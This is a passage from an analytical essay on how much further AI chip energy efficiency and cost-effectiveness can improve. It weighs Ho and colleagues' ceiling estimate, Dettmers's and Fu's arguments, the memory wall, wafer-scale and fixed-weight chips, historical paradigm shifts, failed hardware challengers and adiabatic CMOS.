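At 1.8 kilowatts, the headroom at each precision would be about a fifth smaller. At either power, the 2023 estimate has held up, and chip makers have used little of the headroom it predicted. The headroom is largest at 4 bits because going from 8 to 4 bits only doubles Rubin's speed, while under the square rule it would quadruple.

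Reaching the ceiling would take larger improvements than the industry plans. Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap that runs to 2037. In it, wire capacitance stays the same, voltage falls only to 0.6 volts, and the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres. These are the model's pessimistic values for C, V and L. With these values and N at 300, the formula gives 2.4 × 10¹⁴ four-bit operations per joule, 16 times Rubin's level. The gain would be 160-fold with N at 30 and only 1.6-fold with N at 3,000. On the roadmap's figures and with N at 300, silicon has roughly one order of magnitude of efficiency left to gain. A second would require either much leaner circuits (a lower N) or better wires and lower voltages than those in the roadmap.

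Better energy efficiency would also save little money. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. A version that used no electricity would have lowered the combined cost by only 9%. The limit on efficiency would matter more if chips became much cheaper or owners couldn't get enough power.

### Has improvement already stopped?

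Dettmers argues that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. In his account, performance per cost peaked around 2018, and manufacturers have since added features that each give a one-time gain. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores (circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices), high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, leaving only better memory and packaging.

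His forecast of one or two more years of scaling follows from this. Each equal gain in AI performance takes exponentially more computation. While chips improved exponentially, each gain cost developers roughly the same amount of money. If chips stop improving, each gain costs many times more than the last, and developers soon reach a physical limit on what they can build.

Dettmers's deeper argument is about the distance data must travel. A processor's small and large caches (stores of data on the chip) use the same technology, but the large ones are slower because their data sits further from the arithmetic units. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient faster than data movement does, so memory takes up more and more of the chip. In January 2026 Dettmers disclosed that an AI model had written more than 95% of the essay's text, largely from his dictation. Relying on the exact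 wording would therefore be unwise, but the argument is his and is worth testing against data.

The evidence is against the claim that costs stopped falling in 2018. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips became about 30% more cost-effective each year, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* reports that the cost of a given 16-bit performance fell 30% a year. These long-run averages could hide a stop in 2018, but Epoch AI also measured a 49% annual rise in cost-effectiveness from 2023, after the supposed stop.

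Dettmers has a much better case on energy. Rubin does four times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, but it has 4.2 times as many transistors (336 billion, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*) and uses up to 3.3 times the power. For 16-bit work, it is little more than four H100s in one package. Meta's MTIA accelerator, an older chip, is more efficient than Rubin, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. At that rate, efficiency should have risen almost fourfold in the four years between the H100 and Rubin, but at full power Rubin is only about 1.2 times as efficient as the H100 for 16-bit work.

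NVIDIA may have given less of the chip to 16-bit arithmetic because customers now want lower precision. At 8 bits, Rubin is 2.7 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 28% a year. This is slower than the historical trend, but at that rate chips would take about 20 years to achieve the remaining 150-fold gain.

Moving from 16-bit work on an H100 to 4-bit work on Rubin raises operations per joule 11-fold. Using fewer bits on the same chip accounts for a factor of 8.75, and all other changes account for a factor of 1.24. Dettmers is therefore largely right about where recent efficiency gains came from.

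He called an end to them too early, at least for speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports NVIDIA's claim that Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation, Blackwell, for 4-bit training. NVIDIA also claims a fivefold gain for running models, but both multiples imply the same speed for Blackwell, so the second is higher because it uses the sparse figure for Rubin. Based on one model, the company projects that a full Rubin rack will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack.

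The next step on NVIDIA's roadmap looks more like what Dettmers predicted. Wccftech reported in March 2025 that NVIDIA planned a Rubin Ultra with four large pieces of silicon instead of two and twice the 4-bit speed. The speed per piece would stay the same, though the plan may have changed since.

He expects scaling to end between December 2026 and December 2027. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100 equivalents and expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If Meta keeps to that schedule, scaling will have continued throughout that period, though much of the growth will come from buying more chips.

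### How much capacity is idle

Fu's reply doesn't depend on new chips improving. He cites DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, which were trained at about 20% of their chips' peak performance, and argues that designing software and hardware together could bring the next tenfold gain. Together AI's summary adds that current models are a "lagging indicator" because developers trained them on older hardware, so they don't yet reflect clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

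Nesov, who comments on AI training in online forums, quotes Meta as reporting 390 × 10¹² operations per second on each H100 while training its largest Llama 4 model at 8-bit precision. That is 20% of the chip's 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵, which matches Fu's utilisation figure, but 39% of its 16-bit peak. Switching to 8 bits doubles the peak, so utilisation halves if the actual speed stays the same. Some of Fu's unused capacity therefore consists of the one-off features on Dettmers's list, which developers have bought but haven't learned to use fully.

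When training uses 20% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, perfect software could make it five times faster, and raising utilisation to 40% would double its speed. Running finished models seems to leave more room for improvement because utilisation is often below 10%. However, much of the unused capacity is idle because the arithmetic units are waiting for data from memory. Better software can reduce the waiting by grouping requests and moving data less often, but it can't change how fast the memory can supply data.

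Dettmers and Fu debated this in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers again stressed memory movement and Fu stressed utilisation. They could both be right, because Dettmers's claim is about how much better the next chip will be, and Fu's is about how much of the present one developers use. Gains from utilisation are also limited, since a developer who already uses a chip's full capacity can't get any more from it.

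### How many bits are left

Going from 16-bit to 4-bit precision took two halvings, and only two more remain before each number is a single bit. A 4-bit format can represent at most 16 values, a 2-bit format four and a 1-bit format two.

NVIDIA's 4-bit format already needs scale factors to work. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, from NVIDIA, describes each number as one of 15 marks on a ruler. Every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale that stretches or shrinks the ruler to fit the group, and a further scale applies to the whole matrix.

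The 8-bit scale adds half a bit to each number, so the format takes 4.5 bits per number. With the same scales, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits and a 1-bit format 1.5. The two remaining halvings would therefore cut the data only threefold, even if models still worked at such low precision. Arithmetic speed might increase somewhat more. On Rubin, going from 16 to 8 bits raised it 4.4-fold, but going from 8 to 4 only doubled it. If each further halving also doubled it, the total gain would be fourfold.

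Dettmers doubts that even this is available. He concludes from his earlier research on number formats that chip makers have already adopted the best ones, and that any further change will trade memory use against speed. He is an authority on the subject, but his conclusion is about models trained and compressed with known methods. The one-bit limit applies to any method. Once each weight takes up one bit, a developer can store less only by using fewer weights.

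### Bringing memory and arithmetic together

For years, chips' memory improved more slowly than their arithmetic speed, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports that accelerators' operations per second doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled every four. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows 20-fold in ten years and memory grows less than sixfold.

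Rubin shows how far computing speed has outgrown memory bandwidth. Its memory delivers 19.2 terabytes per second, less than the 22 announced in January 2026. In the time it takes to read one 8-bit weight, the chip can do about 900 operations. Each token needs only two operations per weight, so Rubin has to process about 450 tokens together to use its full computing speed.

Processing tokens together helps less when conversations are long. Many users' requests can share the weights, but each conversation has its own key-value cache, the stored results for earlier text that the model uses for each new token. The caches of long conversations fill the memory, and the chip has to read each one separately, which takes up bandwidth that grouping can't save. Dettmers counts moving these caches among the most important problems in AI infrastructure.

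Chip designers seem to have begun addressing the limits on data movement. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index that ranks hardware by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic. By that index, capacity for running agents grew faster than computing power. The record covers only one year, but it suggests that data movement doesn't hold back every new generation.

Stacking chips is one way to shorten the distance between memory and processor. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips, and Rubin has eight such stacks beside its processor. The next step would be to put memory directly on top of the processor. By Ho and colleagues' figures, reading a bit from separate memory uses about eight times as much energy as sending it across a chip, so stacking might cut the energy per read by up to that factor. But heat from the processor would have to escape through or around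 the memory, and memory works less reliably when hot. A fault in one layer can also ruin the whole stack.

A designer can instead keep the weights in fast memory on the processor itself. Each Groq 3 chip, which NVIDIA sells alongside Rubin, holds only about 500 megabytes but reads them at about 80 terabytes per second, according to Hashrate Index. NVIDIA projects that adding racks of these chips will raise throughput per megawatt up to 35-fold for models with a trillion weights, but this is the manufacturer's best case, not a measured result.

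Wafer-scale chips take this further. Manufacturers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, then cut them apart. The company Cerebras leaves the wafer whole, so data can cross it without going through slower links between chips. Its current wafer has about 57 times the area of an H100. Cerebras says the wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 21,000 terabytes per second.

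| Design | Memory | Time to read all of it once | Units needed for a trillion 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 288 GB | 15 milliseconds | 2 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 6 microseconds | 1,000 |
| Cerebras wafer | 44 GB | 2 microseconds | 12 |

A model has to read its active weights for every token, so the middle column is roughly the shortest time per token for a model that fills the memory. The last column shows the tradeoff for that speed. Wafers also need special cooling and spare circuits to replace defective ones. The measured speed advantage is much smaller than the difference in bandwidth. In 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, and measured about 2,500 tokens per second for each user on Cerebras hardware and about 1,000 on Blackwell.

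The most extreme design fixes one model's weights in the chip's wiring, so the chip never has to fetch them. In early 2026, the start-up Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens per second for each user from a chip that can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. At 4 bits per weight, that model takes up 4 gigabytes. A single Rubin chip can read that much data 4,800 times per second, so without further tricks it can produce at most 4,800 tokens per second for one user. Taalas acknowledged that its coarse number format reduced the quality of the answers. The owner also can't update or replace the model without new chips. The design may suit a company that runs the same model for years, but it can't be used for training, because training constantly changes the weights.

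Stacked memory and wafer-scale chips are arguably refinements of today's technology. A chip with fixed weights comes closer to a paradigm shift as defined at the start, because it changes how the machine is organised. All three are meant to reduce the overhead of moving data, which Ho and colleagues' ceiling leaves out. Most gain speed but lose capacity or flexibility.

A further gain of 10- to 100-fold in useful operations per joule is therefore plausible without a new paradigm. The industry's roadmap allows perhaps 16-fold from better circuits, fuller use of the chips could double that, and the last two halvings of precision might triple it again. The total is roughly 100-fold, but only if memory keeps up and models still work well with 1-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues estimate that a gain of between about 30-fold and nearly 800-fold remains beyond Rubin, depending mainly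 on how far engineers can pare down circuits, shorten wires and lower voltages.

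## What earlier changes of computing technology show

Once engineers have used up the gains left in today's transistors, efficiency can keep growing only if another technology takes over. The usual reason to expect a successor is that one has always turned up before. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 "famous" calculators and computers of the twentieth century. They used five technologies, which he calls paradigms:

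- electromechanical calculators, such as those used for the 1890 US census
- relays, which are switches moved by an electromagnet
- vacuum tubes, which switch a current without moving parts
- separate transistors
- integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

Kurzweil plotted computing speed per dollar on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, and his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. In his account, each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and another replaces it as it levels off. He counted Moore's law as the fifth such curve, expected it to end by 2019, and thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next.

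He also offers a small mathematical model. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V, so dW/dt = C₁C₂W

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises. But the model has no term for a technology reaching its limits or a successor failing to appear, so Kurzweil is assuming the continuity he wants to establish, and his argument depends on the data.

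### Two longer records

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist Nordhaus used prices and speeds for 253 devices to estimate that the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Since no single test suits both an adding machine and a PC, he linked a series of tests, from simple addition to suites of modern programs, into one index of speed. To check the index, a colleague timed a PC on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person with a pencil, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ according to the index.

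Nordhaus gives his rates in logarithmic form. Converted to yearly factors, they are:

| Period | Yearly growth in computation per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01-fold | over 100 years |
| 1945–55 | 1.57-fold | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 1.53-fold | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 1.44-fold | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 1.24-fold | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 2.1-fold | 0.9 years |
| After 1995 | 1.84-fold | 1.1 years |

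Nordhaus's rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kurzweil's smooth curve, which doubles every three years, would have multiplied computation per dollar by about 10,000 between 1910 and 1950, whereas Nordhaus's rates give a factor of about 12, nearly all of it after the war. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Nordhaus includes labour and running costs. He also warns of large errors in the early data. Still, his series shows a long flat stretch and then a break around 1944. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five.

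The table also shows that the growth rate depended little on which technology was in use. Transistor computers replaced vacuum-tube machines between 1956 and 1961, and growth stayed at about 1.5-fold a year. The slowest period since the war and the two fastest all came after the microprocessor appeared in 1971. Changes of technology may still have kept growth going. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

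The energy efficiency of computing has also improved for decades, a trend often called Koomey's law. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, roughly a trillionfold gain. The efficiency of vacuum-tube machines doubled faster, every 1.35 years until 1958. Progress sped up during the change to transistors and then slowed.

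That change gives an idea of how much a new computing technology can improve efficiency. Between 1959 and 1961, when both kinds of machine were on sale, the most efficient computers did about 100 times as much computation per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. At the average rate of improvement for the whole record, a 100-fold gain takes about ten years. The gain from the change itself was probably smaller, since this compares the best machines with the worst.

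Koomey later corrected the trend in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. Looking separately at the years after 2000, he found that efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years, and data from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower rate almost exactly. The 63-year average had hidden the slowdown, which was already several years old. Koomey attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. Over ten years, efficiency would grow about 80-fold at the old rate and 14-fold at the new one.

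In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) took into account new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

### What four transitions can prove

Five technologies make only four transitions, and four successes out of four would be weak evidence even if each transition had been an independent trial. A process that succeeds 47% of the time will succeed four times in a row about 5% of the time, so the record is compatible with roughly even odds for the next transition.

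Kurzweil's examples weren't a fair test, either, because he chose the machines afterwards. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who has extended Kurzweil's chart several times, explains in *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023) that each dot marks the best price-performance of its day, so technologies that failed don't appear. The best value achieved so far also can't fall, so a chart of records will slope upwards even if most attempts to replace the leading technology fail, and only the steepness of the slope is informative.

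In *Moore's Law over 120 years* (2016), the seven newest data points are all NVIDIA GPUs, after 30 years in which ordinary processors had led. GPUs organise the arithmetic differently, but they are still integrated circuits made of silicon transistors, so they aren't the sixth paradigm Kurzweil had in mind, which was a new kind of switch. They do count as a paradigm shift in the sense used here, because growth continued through a new kind of machine.

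Kurzweil's preferred successor has been slow to arrive. He named carbon nanotubes as one material for three-dimensional circuits, and Kurzweil (2007) told an audience that a nanotube-based circuit was due on the market the following year. Nine years later, Jurvetson wrote in *Updating Moore's Law* (2016) that Nantero, a company he had invested in, had just raised money to increase production of nanotube memory. Kurzweil was partly right about the third dimension, since engineers now stack chips, as in high-bandwidth memory, but those chips are made of silicon.

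He also forecast that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. The best chip listed in the forum post *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* is the H100, at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second for $1,000. That is about 150 times below his forecast, even using the H100's higher "sparse" figure. The list seems to leave out the matrix circuits of a cheaper gaming card, which would narrow the gap several-fold but not close it. At 1.5-fold growth a year, closing a 150-fold gap would take more than 12 years.

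Kurzweil also thought that the time between paradigm shifts was halving every decade, but in Nordhaus's data, relays lasted five years, vacuum tubes 19 and separate transistors 23. The microprocessor has now lasted 55 years, longer than those three together. This could mean that a change is overdue, but it could equally mean that silicon was an unusually good technology and will be unusually hard to replace.

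The most important difference from today may be that every successor worked before it was needed in computers. Telephone exchanges used relays, and radio and radar used vacuum tubes, long before anyone built them into computers. The transistor dates from 1947 and first appears in Nordhaus's data in 1956. A forecaster in 1940 or 1950 could have pointed to an existing component and asked when it would become cheap and reliable enough for computers. The record is therefore good evidence that a working alternative can displace the leading technology within a decade or two, but much weaker evidence that an alternative will appear because the leading technology needs replacing.

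### The rising cost of progress

Jurvetson's *The Moore's Law Update* (2024) goes beyond Kurzweil's data by describing Moore's law as exogenous to the economy, meaning that economic conditions don't affect its pace. If that were true, one could count on a successor to current computing technology without asking who will pay for it.

But Moore's law held because the industry kept hiring researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by nearly 7% a year over about four decades. The essay *Are We Waiting for the Next Computational Paradigm?* cites the paper as evidence that many fields now need more research for the same advance.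 Koomey and colleagues add that Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling, since engineers used it as a target for their progress.

This finding undermines Kurzweil's model, in which the same proportional effort always produces the same proportional gain. It doesn't show that a successor is unlikely, because the more it costs to improve silicon, the more attractive alternatives become to investors. But an alternative has to catch up with decades of work by a very large industry. Reversible computing, for example, has received tens of millions of dollars, compared with trillions for silicon. Vacuum tubes had less to catch up with, because the machines they replaced came from a much smaller industry, and the era of relay computers just before them lasted only five years in Nordhaus's data.

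### Challengers that lost and challengers that won

Kurzweil's chart leaves out the technologies that failed, so the table below compares some of them with those that succeeded, using the same questions for each. The dates and outcomes are public record, but the usual explanations, given in the last column, are harder to check.

| Challenger | Promise | Years | Who paid | Outcome | Usual explanation |
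|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josephson-junction computer | Very fast switching on very little power | Late 1960s to 1983 | Mainly IBM | Cancelled | Memory fell behind schedule while silicon improved |
| Gallium arsenide processors | Electrons several times as mobile as in silicon | 1980s to mid-1990s | Investors and the US military | Radio chips, but not mainstream processors | Costly, fragile wafers and no good equivalent of CMOS |
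| HP's memristor machine | Memory as fast as a computer's main memory that keeps its contents without power | 2008 to 2017 | HP | A prototype with ordinary memory | Memristors weren't ready for mass production |
| 3D XPoint memory | Up to 1,000 times as fast as flash | 2015 to 2022 | Intel and Micron | On sale from 2017, then discontinued | Dearer than flash and slower than main memory |
| CMOS in place of bipolar chips | Much lower power | 1963 to the 1990s | Buyers of watches, calculators and PCs | Replaced bipolar chips in large computers | Bipolar chips ran too hot |
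| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Finer features on chips | Mid-1980s to 2019 | Governments, ASML and chip makers | In mass production | Chip makers had no better way to keep shrinking |
| GPUs for neural networks | Many simple operations at once | 2000s to 2012 | Mostly video gamers | Became the standard | A product already on sale happened to suit the task |

IBM's project failed even though its basic device, the Josephson junction, worked. This superconducting switch operates within a few degrees of absolute zero, and IBM's versions were fast and used little energy. But the fast memory chips that the computer also needed fell behind schedule. By 1983, IBM expected silicon to improve so much before the machine was ready that the remaining advantage wouldn't justify the cost. Research on superconducting logic continues today.

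3D XPoint, a new kind of memory, lost most of its speed advantage when it was built into a complete system. Intel and Micron announced in 2015 that it could be up to 1,000 times as fast as flash, but finished drives responded only about ten times as fast because the rest of the drive and its connection to the computer also took time. The new memory competed with cheaper flash and faster main memory, and sales never grew large enough to bring its price down. Intel wrote off $559 million of inventory when it ended the business in 2022.

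In 2010, HP hoped to have memristor memory on the market by 2013. In 2014 it announced The Machine, a new kind of computer to be designed around this memory. The prototype it showed in 2017 used conventional memory chips.

A technology can take decades to develop and still succeed. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints chips with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier methods used, took more than 30 years from the first experiments to mass production, longer than any of the failures in the table. Its future customers were willing to fund it, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put €1.38 billion into research at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines. The new method also strengthened the leading technology instead of replacing it, since chip makers could add it to factories and designs they already had.

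CMOS had an easier route. When IBM sold its first CMOS mainframes in 1994, they were slower than its best bipolar ones, and CMOS models took a few more years to overtake those. But CMOS had already been earning money for decades in products that needed low power more than speed. All three winning technologies had a paying market or committed buyers before they were the best at the job in question. Among the losing technologies, only gallium arsenide kept a sizable market, in radio equipment.

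The sample is far too small and too hand-picked to establish this pattern as a rule. People remember the failures that famous companies announced boldly, while many smaller ones left no record. Successes are easy to recognise only in hindsight. In 1995, for example, a sceptic could reasonably have counted extreme-ultraviolet lithography as a failure.

### The moving target

IBM's decision in 1983 illustrates how the incumbent, the technology now in mass use, keeps improving while a challenger is being developed. Suppose a challenger is ten times better than the incumbent is today but needs eight years to reach the market. If the incumbent improves 1.5-fold a year, it will be 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 times better by then, or about 2.6 times better than the challenger.

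A tenfold lead lasts only 5.7 years at that rate (log 10 divided by log 1.5). The result depends heavily on how fast the incumbent improves:

| Incumbent's progress over the eight years | Total gain | Challenger on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold a year, as in 1985–95 | 380-fold | 38 times worse |
| 1.5-fold a year | 25.6-fold | 2.6 times worse |
| 1.28-fold a year, as with 8-bit efficiency from the H100 to Rubin | 7.2-fold | 1.4 times better |
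| 1.5-fold a year for four years, then none | 5.1-fold | 2 times better |
| None | 1 | 10 times better |

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, then, almost any challenger that took eight years to develop was bound to lose. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how chip makers in those decades had little reason to experiment. A new chip design costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and the next generation of ordinary processors could quickly overtake a specialised chip.

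Many past failures are therefore weaker evidence about the future than they seem. Earlier challengers failed mainly because existing chips kept improving, and if Dettmers is right that GPUs have nearly stopped improving, that obstacle is disappearing. Anyone who argues that hardware is about to hit a ceiling should accept that a successor would then have an easier time. But a stall would only remove the competition from improving chips, and would not have made HP's memristors manufacturable or 3D XPoint cheap.

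The example also assumes that the challenger does not improve during the eight years before launch. If its designers could improve it 1.5-fold a year, it would keep its tenfold lead, although engineers have to finalize a design well before they can manufacture it. A challenger that launched behind, as in the example, could also catch up in a little over three years if it then improved twofold a year against the incumbent's 1.5-fold. Customers would have to buy the worse product in the meantime, as buyers of CMOS watches and calculators did because it suited their needs.

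A tenfold advantage also has to apply to the whole task. Comparisons usually set a figure for one component of the challenger against a figure for the incumbent's complete product, as with 3D XPoint. If engineers speed up one part of a task tenfold and that part took half the time, the whole task runs only 1.8 times as fast. Few challengers could lose that much of their lead, wait eight years and still compete.

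### The hardware lottery

Hooker's essay, written when she was a researcher at Google, is mainly about the reverse influence, how machines affect which ideas succeed. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each weight. But ordinary processors handled instructions one at a time and fetched data through a single narrow channel to memory. This design suited logical rules, the focus of much AI research, far better than the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need.

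Engineers tried to build alternatives. The Connection Machine of 1985 had a highly parallel design, but Hooker counts it among several machines that favoured the programming languages of logic-based AI. Its maker went bankrupt after losing funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Other teams built chips specifically for neural networks, including an analogue one in 1991. Hooker calls some of these promising but says custom silicon was too expensive without a consumer market.

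GPUs solved the problem, although manufacturers had developed them for graphics, which also consists of many simple operations done at once. Sales to gamers had already paid for the factories. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. The processor count fell by a factor of more than 2,500, but the saving in cost or energy was smaller because each GPU contains many small processors of its own.

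The hardware lottery helps the case for a breakthrough in one way. If today's methods won partly because they suited GPUs, there may be better methods that lack only suitable hardware. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chip makers now optimise for transformers, which may leave rival language models without efficient hardware. One such rival is text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word.

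The hardware lottery makes it harder for a company to sell a new kind of chip, though, because its customers' models were developed on GPUs and the new chip has to run programs that suit its competitor. Hooker notes that hardware pays off only if its use lasts more than three years, which pushes designers towards operations that are certain to stay in demand, such as matrix multiplication. Chips for a new kind of model are hard to sell because buyers want evidence that the model works, and researchers need the chips to produce that evidence.

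*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language processing, recommends that researchers write algorithms for new platforms before the hardware is widely available, which would also create a market for the hardware. Writing the algorithms costs much less than building a chip, and it would show earlier whether the chip is worth building.

Supporters of almost any failed idea can also use the hardware lottery as an excuse, saying that the idea never had the right machine. Hooker admits that evidence is limited because nobody can rerun history with different hardware. Neural networks are a convincing case because suitable hardware eventually became available. Until that happens for a given idea, nobody can tell whether it failed because of the hardware or because the idea was bad.

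### How often technologies jump

A systematic count avoids some of the bias in picking famous cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends in the history of technology. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the trend an advance came. Suppose a trend stands at 600 and grows by two a year, and a new device reaches 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the device came 95 years early.

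Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump of more than 100 years' progress that clearly broke with the earlier trend. These figures are upper bounds because the researchers started from around 90 suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. A forum post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 8% of the 50.

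None of AI Impacts' case studies is about computer hardware. In a trend that grows 1.5-fold a year, as a jump equal to 100 years of progress would be a factor of 4 × 10¹⁷, which is not plausible for any device. A ten-year jump would be a factor of 58, and the 1,000-fold chip imagined at the start would be a 17-year jump. The largest jumps in the study came in slow trends. Explosive power per kilogram had risen about fourfold in a thousand years before the atomic bomb raised it some 2,000-fold. Telecommunications capacity grew faster, and AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in it from 1840 to 2015, although optical fibre replaced copper in that time.

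A large jump in one measure also may not bring a jump in value. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten clearest large jumps, including the steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. Even for nuclear weapons, AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. A laboratory record for energy per operation could likewise be a real advance and still be far from making computing cheaper.

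The discovery of high-temperature superconductors is the best precedent for optimists. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin, an advance that would have taken 140 years on the earlier trend. Expert consensus about a limit can therefore be badly wrong, particularly when it depends on a theory of how known materials behave.

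Other jumps followed years of gradual progress. Aeroplanes became faster throughout the 1910s but couldn't cross the Atlantic until their range was long enough. The first plane to cross without stopping, in 1919, travelled about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace points out that observers could have predicted a similar jump in the 1950s, when missiles became able to cross the ocean, because any missile with that range has to be very fast. A new kind of chip could likewise improve for years while still too unreliable or expensive to sell, then appear to overtake silicon suddenly. Anyone following its error rates and costs would have some warning.

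## Prototypes that use less energy for ordinary digital logic

Two technologies could run existing kinds of programs on much less energy, and engineers have built working circuits with both. Reversible CMOS keeps today's transistors but recovers electric charge that ordinary circuits waste. Superconducting logic replaces the transistors with switches that work a few degrees above absolute zero. The measured savings come from circuits far smaller than an AI chip, and the largest claimed savings are estimates from models.

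### How a circuit can recover its charge

To turn a 0 into a 1, a chip charges a wire and the transistors attached to it, which together act as a capacitor with capacitance C. An ordinary chip connects this capacitor abruptly to a supply at voltage V. A charge of CV flows in, so the supply delivers CV² of energy. The capacitor stores half of this, and the other half turns into heat as the charge flows. When the bit returns to 0, the stored half turns into heat too. Each change of the bit therefore loses ½CV². Transistors with less resistance wouldn't reduce the loss, because the charge would only flow faster.

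An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually over a time T, so the capacitor's voltage never lags far behind. The current is then a steady CV/T. Flowing through a resistance R, it produces a total amount of heat equal to

(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T)CV²

When the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply, which can reuse it for the next step. *Low-Energy and CPA-Resistant Adiabatic CMOS/MTJ Logic for IoT Devices* (2021) notes that this saves energy only if T is longer than 2RC, because at T = 2RC the formula gives the usual ½CV².

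If RC is 10 picoseconds and the ramp takes 1 nanosecond, the loss is 0.01CV², one-fiftieth of the loss from abrupt switching. But a simple adiabatic clock has to rise, hold, fall and hold again. At 1 nanosecond per step, the cycle takes 4 nanoseconds, so the circuit runs at 250 megahertz. Matching the throughput of an ordinary chip running at 2 gigahertz would take about eight times as many circuits.

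*RENESIS* (2026), a method for converting ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, describes the tradeoff between energy and time as essentially one for one. Any adiabatic circuit looks more efficient when it runs more slowly, so an energy figure means little without the throughput. Most adiabatic designs also carry each signal on a pair of wires, which adds area.

Slowing the circuit stops saving energy once leakage dominates, because a longer cycle gives the transistors more time to leak. The voltage ramps also need an efficient source, usually a resonator, in which energy swings back and forth between a coil and the capacitors. A resonator's quality factor, Q, is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses per cycle, so it can reuse its energy roughly Q/2π times. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) explains that approaching full energy recovery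 in CMOS requires ever-longer ramps and an ever-higher Q.

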